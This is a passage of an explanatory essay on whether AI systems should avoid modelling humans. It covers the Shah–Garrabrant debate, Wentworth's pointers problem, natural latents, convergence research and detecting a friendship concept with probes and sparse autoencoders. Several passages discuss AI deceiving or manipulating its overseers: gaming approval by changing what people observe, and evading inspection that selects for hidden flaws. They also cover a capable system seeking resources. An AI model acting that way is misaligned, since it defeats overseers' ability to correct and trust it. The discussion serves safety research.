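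Shah also doubted that developers could accept the loss of usefulness, because if one company keeps its systems ignorant of people, a competitor can build more useful ones. Shah saw two ways around this. Governments might coordinate very strongly to stop competitors from doing so, or one group might get so far ahead that its system could change the world's situation before anyone caught up. In the second case, the system would have to help carry out a global plan without being able to consider how society would react. People would have to devise the plan themselves and use the system only for some narrow purpose, such as inventing a technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, but admitted to having little more than intuition for that view.

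### What a system learns from its overseers

If an AI system designs a transistor, engineers can measure how fast it switches without judging the reasoning behind the design. They can also read the reasoning and give low marks to steps that look careless or deceptive. Shah thought feedback on reasoning could make systems much safer, since a system can get good results by methods its developers would never accept.

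As Shah conceded to Garrabrant, such feedback also teaches the system about its overseers, because nobody has a complete, impersonal standard for good reasoning. Garrabrant took this as a reason to consider doing without the feedback. Shah thought it showed how much developers would lose under a ban on human models, since they would have to give up one of their main ways of correcting a system.

Two well-known safety methods depend on feedback of this kind. In iterated amplification, people break hard questions into easier ones for AI helpers to answer, and a system learns from the combined work. In debate, two AI systems argue before a human judge. Developers could run either method using feedback on results alone, but neither Shah nor Garrabrant saw much point in that. Debate would be little more than a competitive game if no one scrutinized the arguments.

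Even so, Shah thought that how much a system models people depends mainly on its task, and less on where its feedback comes from. A system that designs transistors improves by learning about transistors, or perhaps about how people think about transistors, even if a person reviews its work. A system for sales or marketing improves by learning to predict customers. Shah guessed that feedback on a physics system's reasoning might multiply the information it has about people by ten, a number Shah admitted making up, whereas for a sales system the increase might be 1 percent. If the guess is roughly right, feedback on reasoning makes the most difference in the systems Garrabrant wants to build, although those systems may still have very little information about people.

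Shah supported this view with a thought experiment. In some simple experiments on iterated amplification, a program broke up the problems instead of a person. If a person took over and gave the same answers, the system would receive the same training and so learn the same things. Garrabrant accepted this, but only because the problems were too simple for the answers to reveal anything about how people think. Harder problems require people to use their judgement, and their answers will contain traces of it.

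Overseeing a system also conflicts less with keeping it ignorant of people than it first appears, because developers can inspect the system's reasoning without training it on what they find. This inspection teaches the system nothing directly, although repeated debugging still selects for flaws that inspectors miss. Garrabrant's plan depends on inspection, since someone has to check that the system isn't thinking about people. But developers following it would give up using people's judgements to shape how the system reasons.

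That loss is more serious if the overseers' judgements are poor. Shah expected overseers to judge well enough to prevent manipulation, even though the system would learn something about them. If Garrabrant is right that overseers couldn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate modelling, their feedback would teach the system about them while providing little safety.

Shah was also more worried about the long run. Shah mostly accepted that ignorance of humans would make a system safer if it were only somewhat more intelligent than people. But a far more capable system with goals of its own might seek more resources, investigate the outside world to get them, and quickly learn about people. Its training would not have taught it to help them. With good oversight, developers could at least hope that the system was trying to do what they wanted. Garrabrant agreed that a system without human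 models could only be a temporary measure, because somebody would eventually have to introduce human values.

### Respecting people requires concepts of them

A system's goals and prohibitions can refer only to things the system represents. For example, a machine needs a concept of paperclips to maximise them. Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to enrol patients in a drug trial only if they consent. A system with no concept of consent can check for a signature, but a signature looks much the same whether the patient understood the risks or signed because a recruiter kept pressing. Either signature would satisfy the goal of collecting signatures. To tell the two cases apart, the system has to represent something about the patient's mind.

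John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, described the general difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. Most of what people value consists of latent variables, which are things they infer and can't observe directly. A smile is visible, but what matters to people is whether the person behind it is happy. Let *X* stand for the hidden facts, *O* for what someone observes, and *u*(*X*) for how good the hidden facts are by that person's values. The person wants *u*(*X*) to be high, but can act and give approval only on the basis of an estimate:

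$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X)\mid O\,]$$

An AI that optimises for approval can raise this estimate by changing *O* without changing *X*. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In some of these worlds there is a genocide in an obscure country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it. The person gives a low rank only to the worlds where mass graves appear in the news. The AI may then conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

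Asking people to rank the AI's possible actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the consequences. They may even lack the concepts to understand some actions, as a premodern thinker would have lacked the concepts to understand genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either. Most people care whether strangers they will never meet are happy, but their choices don't show this because they can't affect those strangers.

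Wentworth concludes that an AI with no notion of a person's latent variables can't meaningfully learn values that depend on them. It would be like learning to imitate a text-search program without being able to take in text. An AI with no concept of trust would have the same problem if developers told it never to betray anyone's trust.

This argument is more convincing for deceiving or overriding people than for physically harming them. Developers can express many limits on physical harm without mentioning minds, such as a maximum dose of a drug or a maximum force for a robot arm. People set these limits, and the system only has to obey them. But deceiving someone means giving them a false belief, and overriding someone means acting against their will, so a rule against either has to refer to minds.

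A system also needs these concepts only if it is responsible for respecting them. If scientists isolate a protein-design system and run the drug trial themselves, they can obtain consent. Kumar and Garrabrant mention several lines of safety research that don't depend on models of people, including containment, impact measures and systems that people can safely interrupt. Shah replied that this research aims only to show that a system is safe, and that the system would still need to model people to be useful. Kumar and Garrabrant partly agree, noting that impact measures make most sense for systems that act directly in the world, and that such systems will probably have to model people anyway.

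Having the concept isn't enough to make a system behave well, since a swindler has it too. Developers also have to make the system's goals refer to it, and nobody has a reliable way to do that. The system's version of the concept may also differ from the human one. In a reply to Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expected an advanced AI's concepts to match ours fairly well for predicting the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. But he expected the match to get worse as the concepts came to involve actions. Consent and trust are largely about how to act towards people, so they may be among the concepts most likely to differ.

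Research on matching concepts between minds has so far rarely covered social concepts. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) notes that Wentworth and a collaborator usually illustrate their work with examples like gases and dogs, and rarely with friendship or loyalty. A commenter there asked whether honesty would make sense to a superintelligence. Ant traps fool ants into carrying poison home as food, but few people would call the person who sets one dishonest, perhaps because nobody thinks of ants as something we communicate with. A superintelligence might understand honesty but regard people as we regard ants. Another commenter noted that "dishonest" already implies disapproval, which is one reason people hesitate to apply it to an ambush in a war. A system that learned only which statements were false would miss this part of the word's meaning.

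Developers who keep social concepts out of a system are relying on it having little to do with people. Keeping the concepts in means developers have to give the system the right values, and if they fail, the system will be capable of deception.

### Whether any useful ontology leaves people out

Another objection from the 2019 discussion was that developers couldn't remove human influence from an ontology. One participant argued that practically every ontology people use is implicitly human, with quantum field theory as the only likely exception. For example, a sensible impact measure ignores the countless air molecules a robot moves whenever it acts, but counts a vase it breaks. Choosing to count the vase already builds in a human view of the world. Stanford HAI's *When AI Imagines a Tree* describes a related 2025 paper, which argues that research on chatbot bias should examine chatbots'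 assumptions about what exists as well as the values they express.

Another participant replied that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, such as a system manipulating its operators, and that independence from humans was never a goal in itself. A definition of "human-independent" that permits only the concepts of fundamental physics is the wrong one. Developers should instead ask which concepts contribute to each of the dangers that worried them. By that standard, counting broken vases is harmless. So is another commenter's example, a simple statistical model that predicts which crimes a police force will solve. Its data come entirely from human behaviour, but it cannot use them to plan a crime.

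The reply refutes the claim that any human influence makes the project pointless, but it doesn't show that developers can get a useful system while avoiding the hazards. The first participant answered that fundamental physics could still serve as a benchmark, since each departure from it shows where assumptions about people may have entered. The participant also worried that pressure to reduce human modelling might mainly eliminate explicit models and leave implicit ones that are harder to understand. That would be a serious problem for Garrabrant, whose argument for banning thoughts about people depends on overseers being able to spot them.

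### Choosing what AI works on

Shah and Garrabrant both thought that building a powerful science AI without human models would probably fail. They disagreed more about the alternatives. Shah believed that better oversight of ordinary systems had a good chance of substantially reducing the danger, and so preferred to work on that. Garrabrant was pessimistic about every approach, and so wanted researchers to keep both options open.

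A calculation from the 2019 discussion supports spreading effort across different safety measures. Suppose developers have three measures, each of which would prevent a disaster 60 percent of the time on its own. If they fail independently, at least one works in about 94 percent of cases (1 − 0.4³). If they always fail together, they prevent a disaster in only 60 percent of cases. Measures that don't require a system to understand human values may fail for different reasons from those that do, so they could be worth having even if they aren't the most promising individually. Shah wasn't persuaded to put resources into systems without human models, but became slightly more interested in them after accepting that feedback on reasoning might introduce unnecessary risks.

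Shah and Garrabrant also agreed that some jobs give AI systems more reason to model people than others. Shah wanted developers to steer AI towards physics, engineering and manufacturing and away from sales, marketing and recommending content, and thought it plausible that nobody should build systems for tasks close to manipulation. Shah saw this mainly as coordination between developers, largely separate from technical research. It would restrict what systems do without changing the concepts they have. A language model that had learned about friendship from novels would still have that knowledge when used to design transistors.

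## The view that social concepts will form whatever developers do

Both those who propose excluding social concepts and those who object assume that developers have a choice. Wentworth, whose pointers problem is a reason for keeping the concepts in, also has a theory on which developers may have little choice. The slides for Wentworth's talk *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* describe an abstraction as a summary of one part of the world that keeps the information relevant to distant parts and drops the rest. For example, a gas has a huge number of molecules, but its pressure, volume and temperature are enough to predict nearly everything it does to distant objects. Under the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and many different kinds of mind will converge on roughly the same ones.

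If friendship is a natural abstraction, deleting the word from the training data won't stop a system from learning the concept when the data still shows how people treat each other. But the hypothesis gives no reason to expect a system to form concepts of things that leave no trace in its data. People who have lived only in the tropics may have no concept of snow, though they would soon form one in Norway. Similarly, a system trained only on protein structures may have no concept of friendship.

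### Two conditions on a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two models that make the same predictions must also share a concept. Let *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ be parts of the world that both models observe, and let Λ be a latent variable, such as the happiness behind a smile. Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that the parts are independent of each other once Λ is known:

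$$P[X=x\mid \Lambda=\lambda]=\prod_j P[X_j=x_j\mid \Lambda=\lambda]$$

The second is redundancy, which means that each part alone is enough to work out Λ, apart from a small error ε:

$$H(\Lambda\mid X_j)\le \varepsilon \quad\text{for every } j$$

Here *H* is the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing one part, measured in bits. Mediation can also hold approximately, with an error equal to the divergence between the true distribution and one that satisfies the condition exactly:

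$$D_{KL}\Big(P[\Lambda,X]\,\Big\|\,P[\Lambda]\prod_j P[X_j\mid\Lambda]\Big)\le\varepsilon$$

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium satisfies both redundancy and mediation. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and once the temperature is known, measuring one chunk gives almost no further information about another chunk some distance away. A complete list of the molecules' positions and speeds would satisfy mediation but not redundancy, since no single chunk is enough to determine the whole list. Recording only whether the gas is "hot" or "cold" would roughly satisfy redundancy but fail mediation, because the exact temperature of one hot chunk would still give information about the exact temperature of another.

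Wentworth and Lorell prove that if one model has a natural latent, its value can be computed from the latents of any other model that makes the same predictions about the parts, provided those latents fully explain the connection between the parts. The second model's latents must determine whatever the parts have in common, which includes the temperature because each part reveals it. They also prove the converse, that only natural latents are guaranteed to be computable in this way. This is because the second model could use the whole of *X*₁ as its latent, and a concept could then be recovered from it only if *X*₁ alone reveals that concept.

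The converse also shows a limit of the theorem, which guarantees that a concept can be translated but not that the other model has formed it or uses it. A model that stores all of *X*₁ has no separate variable for temperature, although an outsider could calculate the temperature from what it stores. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally for the stronger claim that the other model will form and use the concept. A natural latent is both the smallest summary that still predicts well and something that many inputs agree on. A system with limited room to pass information along will tend to keep the smallest such summary, and a system that can't rely on any one input will tend to track what many inputs agree on.

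### Friendship as a hidden variable

Suppose two people are friends with probability 1/2. Each act between them is warm with probability 0.9 if they are friends and 0.1 if they are not, and nothing else connects the acts. The probability that two acts are both warm is

$$\tfrac12(0.9)^2+\tfrac12(0.1)^2=0.41$$

If the acts were unrelated, it would be 0.25. Two cold acts also have probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed orders has probability 0.09. The information the acts share is therefore

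$$I(X_1;X_2)=H(X_1)+H(X_2)-H(X_1,X_2)\approx 1+1-1.68=0.32\text{ bits}$$

Friendship fully explains the correlation between the first act and the second. Someone who already knows whether the two are friends can't predict the second act any better by learning about the first, so mediation holds exactly.

Redundancy fails for single acts, because one warm act raises the probability of friendship to 0.9, which still leaves 0.47 bits of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. Wentworth and Lorell face the same problem with a biased die, since one roll reveals little about the bias, so they treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the next 500 as another. Acts can be grouped into batches in the same way. Under their error bound, if the other model's latent mediates with error ε_med and each batch leaves ε_red of uncertainty about friendship, that latent leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red of uncertainty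 about friendship. In the table, ε_med is zero, so the bound is 2ε_red.

| Acts in each batch | Uncertainty about friendship after one batch (bits) | Most uncertainty another model's latent could leave (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.005 |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when each batch is a single act, but when each batch has ten acts, any model that fully explains the connection between the batches contains nearly all the information about whether the two people are friends.

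Tracking friendship also improves prediction. A predictor that ignores the past has 1 bit of uncertainty about each act. Information about whether the two are friends lowers this to 0.47 bits, and language-model training rewards this kind of reduction. Ten acts can occur in 1,024 sequences, but only the number of warm acts helps to predict the eleventh. A model with limited capacity can keep that number and discard the rest. The number then works as a friendship variable, even if the word "friend" never appears in the data.

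Real friendships are messier, because people are warm to almost everyone at Christmas, so two acts on the same day can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to friendship. Choosing acts further apart in time helps, much as choosing distant chunks of gas does. A harder problem is that the calculation finds whatever variable explains the acts in the data, which may not be friendship. A patient swindler is also consistently warm until the victim's money runs out. A model that saw only the warm period would form a concept covering both friends and swindlers, and would need other evidence to separate them. The argument therefore supports the claim that a system that observes a lot of human behaviour will form some variable for lasting personal bonds. It gives weaker support to the claim that this variable will match what English speakers mean by friendship.

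### Why a machine's concepts might be alien

In *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, Del Rivo gives three reasons to expect less agreement between AI and human concepts. First, there may be no single correct way to divide up reality, so that human concepts reflect human needs and brains, and an alien visitor would notice different things. Second, concepts that humans lack may be more useful for hard tasks. Third, the structure of the world may be so unlike everyday human thinking that a system moves further from human concepts as it learns more.

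How much this matters depends on the kind of concept. Del Rivo considers three:

- Empirical concepts, such as dogs, tables and particular people, are unlikely to become alien once a system can pick them out reliably, because there may be no better way to recognise a dog than by the features people use.
- Theoretical concepts are very likely to become alien. Physicists have replaced most of the ancient Greeks' ideas about matter, while the concept of a dog has hardly changed.
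- Specialised concepts, such as a pawn in chess, exist because people invented them for a purpose, so it is much less clear that different minds would converge on them.

Social concepts don't fit neatly into one of these classes. A person is an empirical object, but marriage and godparenthood are more like pawns, because they depend on rules that people made up. An alien that had never met humans would have no reason to invent the concept of a godparent, but the concept would help it predict who will attend a christening, just as a system predicting chess players' moves needs the concept of a pawn. Even a parochial concept is part of the world for anyone who has to predict the people who use it. Parochialism is therefore a stronger reason to expect social concepts to be missing from a system that never deals with people than from one that does.

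Yudkowsky's objection is more fundamental. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's claim that an AI's thinking is "utterly alien on a staggering scale" and traces most of their disagreement to it. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 percent chance of being basically right. In that case, Wentworth thinks, people could not reliably give a powerful AI instructions, because their words would not translate faithfully into its concepts. An AI that cared about keeping humans around would care about its own version of "humans", and might replace people with something that fitted that version and took fewer resources.

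In reply, Yudkowsky distinguished concepts that depend only on the environment from *reflective* ones, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might lack this concept and instead classify problems by which of several methods solves them. Yudkowsky regards human values as heavily reflective too. Another commenter pointed out, for example, that many of the things people value are their own feelings, such as delight or the absence of pain, and that people also want some control over their futures.

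Several other commenters answered that something can be reflective for the people who have it and an ordinary fact for an outsider. What a person finds easy depends on that person's mind, but so does what the person will do next, which a predictor has to get right. The predictor could learn what humans find easy without consulting its own sense of ease. The commenters disagreed about whether marriage is reflective. One listed it with apples and gluons as a non-reflective concept. Another pointed out that after an annulment and a divorce, a Catholic priest might say that a couple had never been married, while other people would say they had. A good predictor could handle this by representing what each person believes about the marriage, which takes more social knowledge than applying a single definition.

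Yudkowsky also guessed that their larger disagreement was about whether training can reliably point an AI at any chosen goal, even if the AI has a concept that fits. Wentworth also doubted that training could do this, but hoped other methods would. Their dispute about concepts is therefore narrower than their difference in outlook suggests.

If a model learned concepts unlike ours, that would not help developers who want to keep social concepts out. Suppose a model that predicts well has no concept of friendship, but tracks forty quantities related to contact, debts, shared risks and past exposure. It could still predict who will keep a secret and who can be talked into revealing one. Developers who searched it for a concept of friendship might find nothing and wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing about people.

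### Two meanings of "human values"

Whether a system will form a concept of human values depends on what "human values" means. In one sense, it means whatever people use the term to mean. A system trained on human writing will learn this sense as it learns any other common phrase, whether or not the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The online post *Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* argues that a model that has to predict the whole internet would learn the concepts of betrayal, autonomy and fairness just as it would learn the concept of a tree, because people talk about these things so often and so much of what people do depends on them. The model's concept of fairness would be fuzzy, as people's concepts of it are.

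The post also suggests that "pretend to be honorable while amassing power" is a much rarer pattern in text than honour itself, so a model is less likely to settle on it. This is only slightly reassuring, because histories and novels contain plenty of hypocrites, and a model that couldn't represent them would predict those books badly.

In the other sense, human values are what people would care about after reflecting with far more knowledge and time than anyone has. Text contains many attempts to describe these values but no confirmed examples, and someone shown ten examples might not recognise them. One commenter on Wentworth's post nevertheless expected, with less confidence, that a predictor would represent the direction in which people's values develop, just as an adult can often guess what a young cousin will care about later. Another replied that neither what people say they want nor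 what they would endorse on reflection forms a coherent framework for circumstances very different from today's.

The two senses matter to different sides of the debate about human models. The knowledge that Kumar and Garrabrant fear, such as what impresses a reviewer or what someone would pay to keep hidden, is about people as they are, and human text is full of it. A concept of what people would want on reflection would be the best thing to build into a system's goals, but it is the least likely to form by itself.

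### Whether different models converge

If natural abstractions exist, models with different designs and training data should come to represent things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that they do, and that the similarity grows as models improve. The researchers compared 78 vision models by taking an image, finding its nearest neighbours in each model's space of activations, and counting how many neighbours two models had in common. The models that did best on other tasks had the most neighbours in common with each other. The researchers then gave language models captions from Wikipedia and vision models the matching pictures. Better language models had more neighbours in common with vision models, although the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1.

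Huh and colleagues suggest that few representations work well for many tasks at once, that larger models are better at finding them, and that networks tend towards simple solutions. These are also reasons to expect a concept like friendship, which helps with many predictions, to form repeatedly. But they recognise that two models' representations can match only on information that both models receive. A photograph can show two people embracing, but it can't convey a belief in freedom of speech, and it can hardly show that someone kept a promise. So the level of agreement between models given pictures and models given captions, whether low or high, is weak evidence about whether models converge on social concepts.

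Later work suggests that models converge on which items are close together, but not on how far apart they are. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, pointed out that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance, because they have more activations per layer and more layers from which to pick the best match. They corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions and measuring how much similarity remained. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

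*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers connected all the items in each model by the shortest possible network of links, then checked which links the models shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally rose with model size, but it weakened when the links had to match in length too. If social concepts behave the same way, two models might both place friendship nearer to trust than to employment but differ a great deal in how near they place it.

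Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, are more sceptical. The original test used only 1,024 pairs, so two models could pick the same neighbour simply because nothing closer was available. With 15 million pairs, agreement on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. This was still far above chance, but the models now shared little beyond broad categories. Given a picture of a car, a vision model might find another car in the same pose, while a language model found a caption about the same make. Models of the same type, such as two vision models, still agreed well in the larger collection. This suggests that two language models may agree about friendship in some detail. A system trained only on video might share the broad category of people who like each other without separating friends from allies or polite colleagues.

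Researchers also disagree about what convergence would mean. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects to inferring a single underlying reality from agreement between models. This objection applies especially to social concepts, since two models may agree about friendship because both learned it from human authors.

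### Emotions, roles and the choice of dictionary

Several of the studies that compare social concepts directly use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. These dictionaries vary between training runs, even on the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same language model and the same text, changing only the random starting weights. They matched each feature in one dictionary with its best counterpart in the other and counted the feature as shared if the two had similar directions. The dictionaries shared 42 percent of their features for Pythia 160M, a small model, and 30 percent for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had about 131,000 features. Across nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M, about 35 percent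 of the features still appeared in only one.

The language model was the same each time and only the tool for describing it changed, so this result is not evidence against natural abstractions. Some features that appeared in only one dictionary were intelligible, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A friendship feature could likewise be missing from one dictionary even though the model represents friendship.

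Features with broad meanings seem to be less affected. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2. On average, a feature from one dictionary had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another, by a somewhat looser test. The unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and removing them damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. As a group, the unstable features occupied much the same region of the activations in every dictionary. Friendship should be among the stable features because stories express it through many different words and events, but this is an inference from the paper's general pattern.

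*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compared the features that sparse autoencoders found in different models. The researchers paired features that responded to the same words, then measured how similarly the features were arranged in the two models. Between two Pythia models, a group of 24 emotion features scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. A group for people and their roles scored 0.50, also against 0.15. Between two generations of Google's Gemma models, emotions scored 0.60 and roles 0.66, both well above the shuffled scores, while countries narrowly failed the significance test. The social groups therefore matched at least as well as many others. But the models in each pair were closely related, and the researchers typically kept only about a fifth of the feature pairs after filtering.

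Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, found a similar result across less closely related models. Jeong gave twelve models short passages describing people who were afraid, grateful, guilty and so on, derived a direction for each of 21 emotional states, including a neutral one, and compared which emotions were represented as similar in each model. Among five families of models, the correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. Two models that behaved in opposite ways on tests of compliance still had a correlation of 0.81, so models can share concepts of emotion without treating people alike. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) found that emotion features in two families of models also predict human ratings of emotion in different languages.

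Jeong's results also depend on how the directions are measured. For Mistral 7B, directions derived from text the model read had a correlation of only 0.09 with those derived from text it wrote. So although different models can represent emotions very similarly when reading, a single model seems to represent them quite differently when reading and when writing.

All of these language models learned from human writing, much of which names emotions. Their similar concepts of emotion are good evidence that developers who train on ordinary text will get such concepts, whichever design they choose. This similarity can't show that the same concepts would form in a system that never read about people, the kind of system that Hubinger's STEM AI and MIRI's medical AI would have to be. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis in a way that favours those proposals. They expect convergence only among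 systems that perform well on many tasks, and think a system built for one purpose, such as predicting the structure of proteins, might find shortcuts that no other system uses.

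## How researchers detect a concept, and whether they can show one is absent

Developers who want to keep the concept of friendship out of a model need a way to check that they have succeeded. Garrabrant's ban on thinking about people depends on such a check too. Most of the tools researchers use to find concepts look for a direction in the model's activation space. These tools are much better at showing that a model has a concept than at showing that it lacks one.

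### Two ways to find a friendship direction

Training a probe requires labelled examples. Suppose researchers write 400 short stories in 200 matched pairs. One story in each pair is about two friends, and the other puts two people who aren't friends, such as a tenant and a landlord, in the same setting. The researchers run each story *x* through the model, record the activations *h* at layer ℓ, and average them over the story's *T* tokens:

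$$\bar h_\ell(x)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}h_{\ell,t}(x)$$

A *linear probe* multiplies each number in this average by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability that the story is about friends:

$$\hat p(x)=\sigma\big(w^{\top}\bar h_\ell(x)+c\big)$$

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *c* until friendship stories get high probabilities and the others get low ones. The researchers then test the probe on stories that weren't used in training. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) used this method on 355 matched pairs of images of construction hazards, and never split a pair between the training and test sets. The probe therefore had to detect the relation in scenes that weren't in its training set. The friendship stories need the same precaution.

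A *difference-of-means* direction needs no training. The researchers average the activations over all the friendship stories *F*, do the same for the matched stories *N*, and subtract:

$$v=\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F}\bar h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N}\bar h_\ell(x)$$

The larger the product *v*ᵀ*h̄*, the more a new story resembles the friendship stories. Jeong built the emotion directions in much the same way, by averaging over several passages for each emotion and then centring the results.

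Both methods pick up whatever distinguishes the two sets of stories. Imagine a model with only two activations, one for friendship and one for cheerfulness. If the friendship stories average (3, 5) and the others average (1, 2), the difference is (2, 3), which points more towards cheerfulness than friendship. A trained probe can learn to discount cheerfulness if some of the friendship stories are gloomy and some of the others are cheerful. If every friendship story is cheerful and no other story is, neither method can tell the two properties apart. Sharkey and colleagues list the need for carefully chosen data among the open problems with probes.

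### A dictionary that nobody labelled

Probes and differences of means find only concepts that researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts from the activations alone. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a long list of feature strengths *z*, and its decoder tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

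ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder, *d*ᵢ. Training minimises the error in rebuilding *h* plus a penalty for using many features at once:

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|$$

A larger λ makes the list sparser. Some versions simply allow no more than a fixed number of active features.

The resulting dictionary has no definitions for its features. To supply them, researchers usually collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and have a language model summarise what the passages share, as Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) describe in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*. For one small model, they gave GPT-5 mini up to 16 passages for each of 36,864 features. Dictionaries now often contain hundreds of thousands or millions of features, so people can check only a small fraction of the summaries.

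Researchers can also calculate which words a feature makes the model more likely to produce. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write the calculation as

$$\text{scores}_i=\mathrm{FinalNorm}(d_i)\,W_U$$

where *W*_U is the matrix that converts the model's last activations into a score for every token, and FinalNorm is the rescaling the model applies just before that step. The first method describes what activates a feature and the second what the feature does to the output, so the two can disagree.

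### Three features with friendship in their labels

Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features, lists both kinds of information. A search for friendship turns up the following three entries, among others.

| Model | Label | Share of tokens on which it is active | Tokens it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22, feature 9951 | "expressions related to friendship and social connections" | 0.284% | " friends" (+3.32), " friend" (+3.27) |
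| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18, feature 5989 | "references to friendships and social connections" | 0.034% | "liness" (+0.30), "ships" (+0.25), "lier" (+0.24) |
| GPT-2 small | "references to the concept of friendship" | 0.000% | " colonization" (+3.11), " linkage" (+2.84) |

The Gemma feature belongs to a dictionary of 16,384 features and is active on about one token in 350. Its ten most promoted tokens are all spellings of "friend" or "friends", with and without capitals or a leading space. Neuronpedia gives it two further labels, written by other language models: "friends or friendship" and "preceding 'friends'". Of the three labels, one describes a subject, one describes a word, and one describes the position just before a word. The promoted tokens best fit "preceding 'friends'", since such a feature would make the model more likely to write "friends" after "she invited her closest". Liu and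 Deng found that about 24 percent of features in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries promote a coherent cluster of tokens like this, and that the share rises towards the final layers, where feature 9951 is.

The Llama feature, by contrast, promotes endings that complete "friendliness", "friendships" and "friendlier", so it probably becomes active once the model has read "friend" and helps predict the rest of the word. Neuronpedia's list also includes " WithEvents" (+0.21), a token from programming. Visual Basic code often contains the phrase "Friend WithEvents", where "Friend" controls which parts of a program may use a variable. Promoting that token is more consistent with a feature for the string of letters than with one for the relation between two people.

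The GPT-2 feature's listed density rounds to zero, which means it was active on fewer than about one token in 200,000. The tokens it promotes, which on Neuronpedia also include " genetics" and " microbiota", suggest biology papers. Its label may fit only a few unrepresentative passages, or none.

Each label is a language model's guess. None of the three entries is good evidence that the model being studied represents friendship as a relation, although a search for the word would count all three. The entries don't show that the models studied lack the concept either, since it could be in other features or layers.

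Even a feature with an accurate label can miss many cases. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model passages that activated a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They examined 1,347 easily interpreted features from a Gemma dictionary of a million. Of these, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges called 79 percent of the missed passages indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83 percent for passages that did activate the feature, so poor imitation does not explain the misses. Most features responded to more than half of the new passages, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that did not respond to shortened versions of the passages that had activated them. On average,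 features in larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new passages.

### Separating the relation from the word

A better test would vary the relation and the word independently. It needs four kinds of story.

| | The word "friend" appears often | The word never appears |
|---|---|---|
| The two are friends | Ana calls Ben her oldest friend and drives all night to sit by his hospital bed | Ana drives all night to sit by Ben's hospital bed, as he once did for her |
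| The two are not friends | A swindler calls Ben "my dear friend" in every letter and empties his account | A debt collector visits Ben every week and takes his furniture |

Let *s*(*r*, *w*) be the average strength of a feature when the relation is present (*r* = 1) or absent (*r* = 0) and the word is present (*w* = 1) or absent (*w* = 0). The effect of the relation is

$$R=\tfrac12\big[s(1,1)-s(0,1)\big]+\tfrac12\big[s(1,0)-s(0,0)\big]$$

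and the effect of the word is

$$W=\tfrac12\big[s(1,1)-s(1,0)\big]+\tfrac12\big[s(0,1)-s(0,0)\big]$$

A feature with strength 10 whenever the word appears and 0 otherwise has *W* = 10 and *R* = 0. If Gemma's feature 9951 tracks only the word, as it appears to, it would be active in the swindler's letters and inactive in the story of the silent night drive.

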